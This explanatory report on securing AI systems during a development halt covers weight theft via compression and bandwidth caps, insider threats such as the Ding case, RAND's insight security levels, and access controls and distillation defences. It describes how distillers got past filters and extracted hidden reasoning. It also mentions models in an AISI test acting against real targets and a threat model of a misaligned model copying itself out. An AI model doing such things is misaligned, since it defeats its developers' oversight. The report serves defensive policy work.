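Compression helps thieves as well as defenders. A thief can compress weights further than a company would, because the company needs them to run quickly and well, while the thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights to about 1.15 bits per weight, and after further training it scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. The table applies the 1.15-bit figure to the 1-terabyte model.

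| Cap on outgoing data | Time at 8 bits per weight | Time at 1.15 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 16 megabits per second (the million-token service) | 5.8 days | 20 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | about 250 years | about 36 years |

The evidence for large models is thinner. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, although it received much less repair training. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress even better, perhaps a hundredfold or more, but they infer this from how accurately they could reconstruct the weights and did not test what the compressed models could do. A cautious authority should still allow for a hundredfold reduction, which would cut the 250 years to about two and a half.

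They also tested two defences. Training a model to resist compression raised the thief's cost by only 3% to 10%. A hidden mark in the weights, recording when and where a copy was in use, was cheap and survived further training, but nobody tested it against a thief trying to remove it. The mark would help investigators trace a stolen copy but would not stop the theft.

Smaller models can be copied out faster. A model with 30 billion weights at 8 bits each would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in under three days, so the holder has to set the bandwidth cap for the smallest dangerous model in the enclave.

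A thief can also use several slow routes at once. If five sites hold the same model and each has a cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all five could take a fifth of the weights from each and finish in under 19 days. The holder should therefore limit the combined rate for all copies, which is easier when there are few. The holder could also rearrange the weights differently at each site so that the pieces do not fit together. Brown and colleagues found a way around this defense for a single layer of a model, but recovering a whole model looked much harder.

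A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from walking out with a drive. Against this, Redwood Research recommends a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and groups of staff who watch one another, which also make theft by insiders harder. A cap also does not prevent distillation, which uses the answers the service is supposed to send, or stop an intruder from running the model where it is.

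Training across several sites is the hardest use to combine with a cap, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates about as large as the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each copy of a model with 671 billion weights would send about 1.3 terabytes at every training step. They also tested a method for reducing this traffic. On a model with 8 billion weights, it cut the total from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, still about six times the size of the model. A cap high enough to allow even this reduced traffic would let a thief take the whole model during one training run. A halt on training removes the need for this traffic.

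## Protecting against insiders and the spread of training methods

If outbound data were capped at 1 megabit per second, copying out a terabyte of model weights would take 93 days, but copying out 2,000 pages of plain text would take only about a minute. Documents of that length can explain how to build and run the computers that train a model. The employees who use these documents every day are best placed to take them.

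Passwords, security keys and separate networks keep out people who lack permission, but not employees who have it. Those employees also know where the valuable files are and which transfers look normal. A spy agency can recruit an employee or plant one. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists bribes, extortion, seduction and planted job candidates among the methods. Some insiders act on their own because they hope to start a company.

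### The theft of Google's designs

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models, and the job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) says that he copied them to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. He pasted the material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

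Ding took more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The list contains no model weights. Ding had meanwhile founded a company in China, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

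According to the indictment, Google had guards, cameras, two-factor authentication, logs of file transfers, and software that compared badge records with login locations. Only staff who needed the stolen documents for their work could open them, but Ding was one of them. A colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China, so that he appeared to be at work.

Google noticed a different set of uploads on 2 December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. According to The Wire China, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing on 29 December, three days after he resigned. They then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. A full search of the same history on 8 December would probably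 have found them before Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer later that month.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. He was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

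It is unclear how much damage Ding did. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This offers defenders little reassurance, because a trained spy would presumably have been harder to catch than Ding, who pitched his company in public.

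### Controls on staff

The first measure is to give fewer people access. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing or leaking something important, independently of the others. With 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one theft or leak in a year is about 63%. With 50 people it is about 5%, but over a ten-year halt it rises to about 39%. The 0.1% is an assumption, since nobody knows the real figure.

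The second measure is to vet people more thoroughly the more they can reach. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The requirements increase from one end of the scale to the other:

| | Lowest level | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and with referees |
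| Repeat vetting | Every 18 months | Every 13 months |
| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems |
| Duties | Standard non-disclosure agreement | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |
| Entry to secure areas | Only with an escort | Without an escort at SenL-5, but never alone |

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* sets the intervals for repeat vetting and also requires a new check when someone moves to a more sensitive role or when monitoring raises a concern. Repeat checks matter because people change after a company hires them. Ding had worked at Google for three years before he began copying files. Even on the 18-month schedule, Google would have checked him again between his first upload and the time he was caught, though this would have helped only if the check had uncovered his Chinese companies.

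Two-person rules work much better for model weights than for training methods, because the second person can stop someone from copying a file but not from remembering a method.

Monitoring can catch some of what the other measures miss. Besides software that flags unusual behaviour, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in may notice something odd. They also suggest "canary traps", in which a company plants false details. If each person receives a slightly different version, the leaked version indicates who it came from.

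The duties employees keep after leaving are the weakest of these measures. The company can close accounts, collect devices and remind people of their agreements, but it can't take back what they know. The experts RAND consulted thought even amateur attackers could exploit former employees. A halt would make this problem worse, because it could put many researchers out of work at once while governments outside the agreement wanted to hire them. Paying those researchers to work on safety may cost less than trying to monitor them.

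AI systems with access to internal files need similar limits. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* treats a misaligned or compromised model as an insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. A coding assistant that can read every file can also leak information by accident when it answers a question from someone with less access. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, complain that specialists in AI and in personnel security hardly draw on each other's work.

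### What a company cannot do without a government

A company can interview an applicant and call their references, but it can't search intelligence files to see whether the applicant has met a foreign spy. The SL5 Task Force calls its five levels the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances. It also offers companies a second option, a formal partnership in which government investigators vet staff and officials decide who gets access. The task force thinks this option gives the strongest assurance, but the partnership may require new laws.

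The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* asks whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring the task force wants, and how a company should screen people who are not US citizens. California's laws are particularly relevant because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there.

AI companies may get government help with vetting their staff. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and Just Security reports that it listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of support. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with personnel security as one of its five areas of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call government vetting a more direct but still imperfect defence against planted operatives.

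### How better methods erode a limit on compute

Rebuilding a model from its training methods is slower than stealing the weights, but the methods stay useful for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method can improve every later model its new owner builds, if the owner has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal group would therefore gain little from the methods for a very large training run, while a state with its own data centres could gain a great deal. Small groups could do more harm with post-training methods, which are cheap to apply and can strengthen open-weight models.

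Better methods also weaken a halt that relies on a compute limit. Suppose an agreement caps every training run at 10²⁴ operations, when a dangerous model takes 10²⁶. If the compute needed for that model halves every *h* months, the cap stops working after

time = *h* × log₂(compute the model needs today / cap)

The ratio here is 100. RAND cites a halving about every eight months, and at that rate the cap would last about 53 months, or 4.4 years. The table shows how long other caps would last and how much time slower progress would add.

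| Compute the dangerous model needs today | Halving every 8 months | Every 16 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cap | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times the cap | 4.4 years | 8.9 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 times the cap | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |

Halving the rate of progress in training methods adds as much time as squaring the safety margin, from 100 times the cap to 10,000 times. This is a strong argument for restricting research into more efficient training, although compliance is much harder to check than the number of chips.

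An authority could instead halve the cap every eight months, but it would then have to police smaller and smaller computers, and the cap would start to restrict universities and ordinary businesses that have nothing to do with dangerous models.

A leak can use up the margin suddenly. If one company has private methods that cut the necessary compute tenfold, and they leak to a rival that has none of them, the cap would hold that rival back for 2.2 fewer years.

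The eight-month figure is uncertain, and its data end in 2023. Automated research could speed up progress, while a halt on large experiments would probably slow it. That rate can't continue forever. Over the twenty-year halt that *A Narrow Path* proposes, it would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about a billion, enough for a single modern chip to train today's largest models in minutes. The calculation is therefore useful for the first few years of a halt but close to meaningless for the last ten.

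### RAND's insight security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's work on protecting model weights to cover training methods. They held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, consulted 20 experts, ten of them remotely, and identified 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain algorithmic insights. The routes fall into the same nine groups as those for weights, but human intelligence, physical access, and access to data or networks account for 25 of the 44, compared with 15 of the 38 in RAND's report. The new routes include looking over someone's shoulder and drawing an employee into talking too freely.

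An important method may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation. The experts gave the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose central idea could leak through an overheard phone call. The company may never learn of such a leak, because it sets off no alarm and removes no files. Encryption doesn't help, because researchers have to understand an idea to use it. The idea also exists in code, slides, messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it, so the company can't reduce it to one guarded copy, as it can with weights.

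The experts considered human intelligence the most serious threat. They also found that even an amateur could use several routes, including exposed passwords and careless settings, because these depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights:

| Level | Main additions |
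|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important devices, and private test versions of AI models |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need to know, security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with their own secrecy agreements, no personal devices, software that watches for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, soundproof rooms, limits on travel and remote work, review of publications |
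| ISL5 | Isolated buildings, government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

Compartments are the main defence throughout. If the data, architecture and post-training teams each know only their own part, a spy in one team can't steal the whole training recipe. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This rule is hard to apply in AI research, where progress often comes from someone who understands several parts at once.

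Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, as well as those for protecting weights at the matching level. If the reviews that place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 are right, neither company can be far beyond ISL3, even if its researchers are careful about what they say. RAND has not tested the levels against real attacks, and its experts disagreed about the upper ones. Several computer security specialists doubted that soundproofing and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of the experts from intelligence backgrounds thought them essential. The experts from intelligence backgrounds have more experience with the relevant attackers, but they are also used to budgets that few companies would accept.

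### What secrecy costs

RAND expects ISL3 to slow work noticeably, and ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a whole organisation operates. Delays are easier to accept during a halt, but they also slow safety researchers, who often need to see how the parts of a system fit together. An authority could give a small safety group access to several compartments, but its members would then know more of the training method than anyone outside it, and would need the closest vetting.

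Secrecy also withholds methods from people who would use them well. The same technique may make a model better both at diagnosing disease and at helping to design a weapon, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which techniques developers should publish. Those who favour secrecy can answer that a halt needs to protect only the methods that make dangerous models much easier to build, leaving most of the science open. But these methods are hard to single out, because a general improvement in training efficiency helps nearly every kind of research and also makes a compute limit less effective. A halt that kept such improvements secret would have to keep some harmless and useful work from the public.

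The burden is likely to fall most heavily on staff of Chinese origin. In April 2025 the judge in Ding's case said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. In an earlier case, the FBI watched Anming Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology researcher, for two years after he refused to spy for the United States. A judge eventually acquitted him, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Just Security reports that in 2026 US officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, until the industry objected.

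Strict vetting need not depend on nationality. The SL5 Task Force assigns vetting levels by what a person can access, so two people with the same access should face the same scrutiny. But a company may find it harder to check the background of someone who has lived abroad, and may reject that person rather than make the effort. Excluding foreign researchers is also poor security, because those who already know the training methods would take that knowledge with them, quite possibly to a country outside the halt.

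Security measures can also make whistleblowing harder. Compartments hide wrongdoing from most employees, and a system that traces leaks can also identify someone who tells a journalist about a broken promise. RAND includes protected reporting from ISL2 upwards, and this can work alongside strict secrecy because a useful report rarely needs to contain a training method. An employee can tell an inspector that the company is training a model above the legal limit without explaining how the model works. This is safe only if the inspector is outside the company, the law permits the disclosure, and the company doesn't monitor the channel the employee uses.

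## Controlling who may use a model through an online service

A company can guard its weights and training methods perfectly and still give dangerous help to anyone with an account. Some plans for a halt would keep certain models in use, so someone would have to decide who may use them and for what. Structured access, which lets outsiders use a model without holding its weights, goes back to *Structured Access* (2022) by the governance researcher Toby Shevlane. Shevlane argued that this works best if the model runs on the developer's servers, since software on a user's computer is much harder to control.

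### Setting up the service

The developer first decides who may use the model. It can accept anyone who pays, exclude certain countries, or admit only people and organisations it has chosen. Anthropic excludes China, Russia and Iran, among other places, and reserves some models for invited users.

Any such rule depends on knowing who is behind an account, and an email address and a payment card are weak proof. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes networks that open thousands of accounts with disposable email addresses, stolen cards, and connections that appear to come from ordinary homes. Others use stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to the service. One suspicious account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft, in about an hour, a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses,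 the group that includes the smallpox virus.

Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an excluded country, and it bans those who fail. This spares most customers the check, but an impostor who raises no suspicion also avoids it. The holder of a dangerous model should verify everyone's identity before granting access, and require each organisation to name the individuals who will use its account.

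The developer then chooses which functions to offer. A chat window lets a person ask questions one at a time, while an API, which lets software send requests to the model, can handle millions a day. The developer may also let users connect the model to outside tools, read its reasoning, or fine-tune a copy that stays on the developer's servers. Each function makes the service more useful but gives an attacker more options. Fine-tuning, for example, can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though the user never has access to the weights.

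Most services also screen requests and responses with a classifier, a program trained to recognise certain content. If it finds something forbidden, the service can refuse or pass the request to a weaker model. This works poorly when harmful and harmless requests look alike, as they often do in biology. In two cases that Anthropic investigated, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Anthropic had built its biological filter to keep novices from making known weapons, so the filter let most of this work through, as intended. Anthropic eventually banned the researchers for using Claude from an excluded region, not for the biology. It concluded that filters can't reliably judge a user's intent in such work, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

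Some misuse is visible only across many requests. A Chinese app studio used Claude to chat with at least 25,000 dating-app users in two weeks, posing as more than 4,700 invented people, but each message looked like ordinary role-play. Developers have to keep records to catch such patterns. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had been promised that it would keep none. It expresses doubt that closely regulated businesses will accept this.

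Records help only if staff or software examine them. Anthropic's main monitor checks 0.2% of some kinds of internal traffic. If the sample is random, the chance that at least one request is checked is 18% for misuse that takes 100 requests and 86% for misuse that takes 1,000. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at this rate.

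Finally, the developer must be able to withdraw access. Banning a single account is easy but often achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them together. Bans also affect innocent users. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3% of those appealed. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher or lower, because not all innocent users appeal and some appeals come from users who were rightly banned.

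### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic offers the same model weights at two levels of access. Tests before release showed that Mythos 5 was much better at hacking than earlier models, so Anthropic limited it to invited members of Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. The public got Fable 5, which blocks a wider range of requests. Both came out on 9 June 2026, according to Willison (2026), and have been available since, except during a government-ordered withdrawal from 12 June to 1 July.

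When Fable 5's classifiers detect hacking, they pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. This arrangement lets chosen defenders use the full model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. But a security specialist without an invitation gets only the older model's help, even for legitimate work.

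A strong model with a filter is still riskier than a weak model, because anyone who words a request so that the filter misses it gets the strong model's answer. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the UK's AISI seems much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding new ways around the filters. If one outside team finds weaknesses that the developer missed, others may too.

The record so far is encouraging but short. Among the notable misuse cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, it found only one that involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that case was distillation. However, Fable 5 had been available for only about two months by then, and the count excludes any misuse that Anthropic did not detect.

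Limiting access to invited users also does not control the model's own behaviour. In July, AISI, a trusted tester, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access deliberately switched on. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the models acted against real targets in ten of these runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. Even a holder that trusts its users therefore needs to restrict what the model can reach.

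OpenAI relies more on checking individuals. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, places fewer restrictions on security work for professionals who verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of whole teams. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests, for users at the highest levels of verification. This approach can serve many more defenders than a list of invited organisations, including small firms that such a list would miss, but it also gives a spy or criminal with convincing documents more chances to get in. An authority that keeps a dangerous model in use during a halt should probably prefer invitations, since it would need to serve few people and could check each of them thoroughly.

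### Two failures among contractors

Anthropic disclosed two failures on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models in its August risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes both.

In the first, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a platform to obtain an API key, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the Mythos class, which was accessible with the key for about two weeks with no biological filters blocking its answers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, cut off the contractors within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not reach any model weights or customer data.

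The quick response shows the value of keeping a model on the developer's servers, since Anthropic could not have withdrawn a stolen copy. But Anthropic's monitoring had not caught the contractors, who might have continued for much longer without the tip. Anthropic checked the logs and considers the risk of harm low. thezvi agrees that the contractors probably did not use the model for biological weapons, and worries more that they might have collected its answers for distillation.

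The second failure was much larger. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges (a request and its answer) in that time. Outside companies had vetted these people, but had vetted many of them too loosely to stop even someone seeking help with known biological or chemical weapons.

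A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking, along with the logging of suspicious requests, so no alerts reached the reviewers. The problem ended in the same month as the tip about the stolen key, and Anthropic made it public in its August report.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whom Anthropic had asked to test the model with dangerous questions. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the tests, and found a few conversations of possible dual use but no clearly concerning misuse.

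These results are reassuring but not conclusive. Staff read almost nothing that Sonnet 5 had not flagged, so they would have missed whatever it missed. Anthropic also argues that harm is unlikely because most of the conversations were short and real help with a weapon would take repeated use over weeks. But the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so someone could have asked for help over many short conversations.

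The search was possible only because Anthropic still had the conversations. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it could have checked only about one of the eleven months. Anthropic now thinks similar problems are more likely to exist, and has raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

A developer could catch such a fault within a day by using every type of account to send harmless test requests that the filter should block, and raising an alarm whenever one gets through. A separate system should record the results, so that one setting can't disable both the filter and the recording. During a halt, inspectors could send these requests themselves.

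### How distillation copies abilities

Even if a service blocks every harmful request, its good answers can be used to train another model. To distil a model in this way, a company first writes or collects many tasks in areas where its own model is weak, such as programming. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then discards the bad answers, often with a model's help, and trains its own model, called the student, on the rest.

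In the simplest form of this training, the student tries to predict each token that the teacher wrote, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's actual token. A token to which the student gave a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the total before averaging, and one at 50% adds only 0.7. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

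The teacher's reasoning is usually more useful to the student than its final answers. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches the student almost nothing about how to find it. A thousand tokens of reasoning show the method and give the student a thousand predictions to correct.

A developer can also benefit from a teacher model without copying its style or even its answers. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used Claude to grade its models' work and to write tasks and solutions for training, while Xiaomi used it to generate both sides of conversations between a programmer and a model.

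Distillation partly defeats control of the weights because whoever trains the student model controls it entirely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that such a model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has also found in its research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the collected exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task. It gives no figures for this effect. If the effect is large, someone could train a model on Fable 5's programming answers and recover some of the hacking ability its filters are meant to withhold.

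Distillation only partly defeats the protection of a model's weights, because it copies only the abilities that the model's answers reveal and the student model can learn. The distiller must also already have a fairly capable model to train. Someone who steals the weights gets everything the model can do, including abilities nobody has tested.

### The scale of distillation, and the denials

Anthropic attributes large distillation campaigns to several Chinese companies. The table gives its counts for 2026.

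| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Method described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained its Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Passed selected users' requests to Claude and extracted its reasoning |
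| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already captured |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

The totals are misleading because they cover periods of very different lengths. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, and DeepSeek averaged nearly 0.9 million a day over its two weeks, well over three times Moonshot's rate.

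Anthropic's figure for Alibaba has also grown. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported in June that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. The September count, which covers a partly overlapping period, is five times as large. Either the traffic surged over the summer, or Anthropic had at first missed much of it.

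Some companies used real customers' requests instead of inventing tasks. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. These requests are harder to detect because they look much like ordinary use. Relaying them also gave an American company access to customers' secrets, including surveillance footage from a user who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military.

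A developer can buy conversations with a model without opening an account. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data sellers, and that MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly warned that other American models were being distilled too. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the "critical core" of how they developed their own models. The agencies thought the Chinese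 government was probably aware of this, but presented no direct evidence that it had directed the campaigns.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* (2026). An embassy spokesperson described them as an attack on China's AI industry, and the six companies did not immediately comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the foreign ministry did not answer the allegations against individual companies or dispute the account of how they routed their requests. In an earlier reply about Moonshot, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies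 had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries.

American officials say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model partly on answers from Fable 5. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported that Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have set a world record, since K3 came out only 15 days after Fable. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that independent researchers also complained of a lack of evidence, and that some of them credited K3's own technical innovations.

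Xia's timeline makes it very unlikely that Fable contributed to K3's pre-training, which takes weeks or months. It does not rule out Fable's use in a late round of post-training, which can be much quicker, and Fable had also been available for three days in June. It also does not contradict the agencies' claim that Moonshot had been distilling older Claude, GPT and Gemini models since at least mid-2025.

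Anthropic's evidence is strongest on the volume of traffic, which it can count on its own servers. Linking the accounts to particular companies takes more judgement, and outsiders can't check those links without Anthropic's data. It is hardest to establish how much the answers improved the Chinese models, since nobody has published a comparison with versions trained without those answers. The campaigns almost certainly happened on a large scale, but that doesn't show that Chinese developers would be far behind without distillation.

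### How well the defences work

One defence makes each answer less useful for training. Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens the passages of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude writes between tool calls.

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how Anthropic tested its defences. The company fine-tuned base models on conversations from its service and measured how much they improved. With the defences on, the models improved clearly less at programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

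Distillers were already trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic reports that one company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick. Nearly all failed, but the company then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Other distillers saved an encrypted reference to the reasoning and got Claude to turn it back into text in a new conversation. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the earlier part of a conversation, a common way of making Claude reveal its reasoning.

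Hiding the reasoning also means that honest users can no longer follow closely how the model reached its answer. thezvi regrets this but accepts it as necessary to prevent distillation.

Limiting how much each account can use the service does little by itself. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 conversations and produces a real improvement in abilities that Anthropic considers high-risk. An attacker with 5,000 accounts would need only about two conversations from each, so the developer has to find connections between accounts. SecureWorld lists signs that the agencies recommend watching for, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and groups of accounts that are active at the same times.

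No single company can see the whole of a campaign spread across several providers. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies want developers to share intelligence. SecureWorld notes that competing companies have no established way to do so, and that the agencies did not say who should organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

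The agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers worse answers, for example with shallower reasoning, without telling them. Distillers who don't know about the change might train on the poor data instead of switching accounts. But the developer may sometimes degrade the service of an honest customer, who has no way of finding out. The service could also mistake an inspector's safety tests for distillation and make the model look weaker than it is. The agencies say developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, and a halt authority should insist that they do.

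The clearest evidence that a defence changed someone's behaviour comes from Z.ai. Before releasing GLM-5.3, its researchers tried to collect Fable's answers about hacking, but gave up because Anthropic's filters made the results worse. They switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker, and they still got useful answers. If several models have similar abilities, what a distiller can learn depends largely on the least protected one.

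Limiting access to invited users appears to have worked best. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. But distillers could learn from other models more easily, so the lack of observed attempts is weak evidence that the invited users' accounts would withstand a determined effort. If a halt closed the public services, those accounts would become much more attractive targets.

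Just Security argues that technical defences alone will not deter Chinese companies, because such defences leave the incentive to distil unchanged, and it calls for government action. Companies replace banned accounts quickly, which supports this view. The agencies report that MiniMax redirected its collection to a newly released Claude model within 24 hours. But a defence that fails to deter companies can still raise the cost of each useful answer, especially if every leading developer adopts it.

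### What this means for a halt

A government can stop further use of a closed model much more easily than use of a published one. Once the developer switches off the service, every account stops working, including those that use false names or stolen keys. This cuts off anyone distilling the model, and the developer doesn't need to identify them first.

Switching off the service does not delete the answers people have already collected, which are easier to hide than weights. Ten thousand conversations of 10,000 tokens each take about 200 megabytes at two bytes per token, thousands of times less than the weights of Kimi K3. As with stolen weights, a government could not confirm that every copy was gone, particularly when resellers had already sold the collections several times.

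Long notice before a halt would give distillers time to collect more of a model's outputs. At the peak rate that Anthropic reported for Alibaba, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, they could collect close to 90 million in a month. The authority could restrict the most capable models to vetted users before announcing a halt. Companies already restrict access this way for commercial and security reasons. Models that companies have kept in-house, such as Anthropic's Model 2, are safe from this kind of collection until outsiders get access.

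Distillation still requires compute, but less than a halt on large training runs would catch. Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight per token. Suppose that Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, and that the student used 32 billion weights for each token. One pass through the whole collection would take

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (151 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²² operations

This is about 3% of the 10²⁴ cap considered earlier for training runs. Training on the smaller collection of 10,000 long conversations would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. Eight chips, each performing a thousand trillion useful operations a second, could finish in 40 minutes. Real training would take longer because developers repeat it and test different mixtures of data, but inspectors who looked only for large data centres would probably still miss it.

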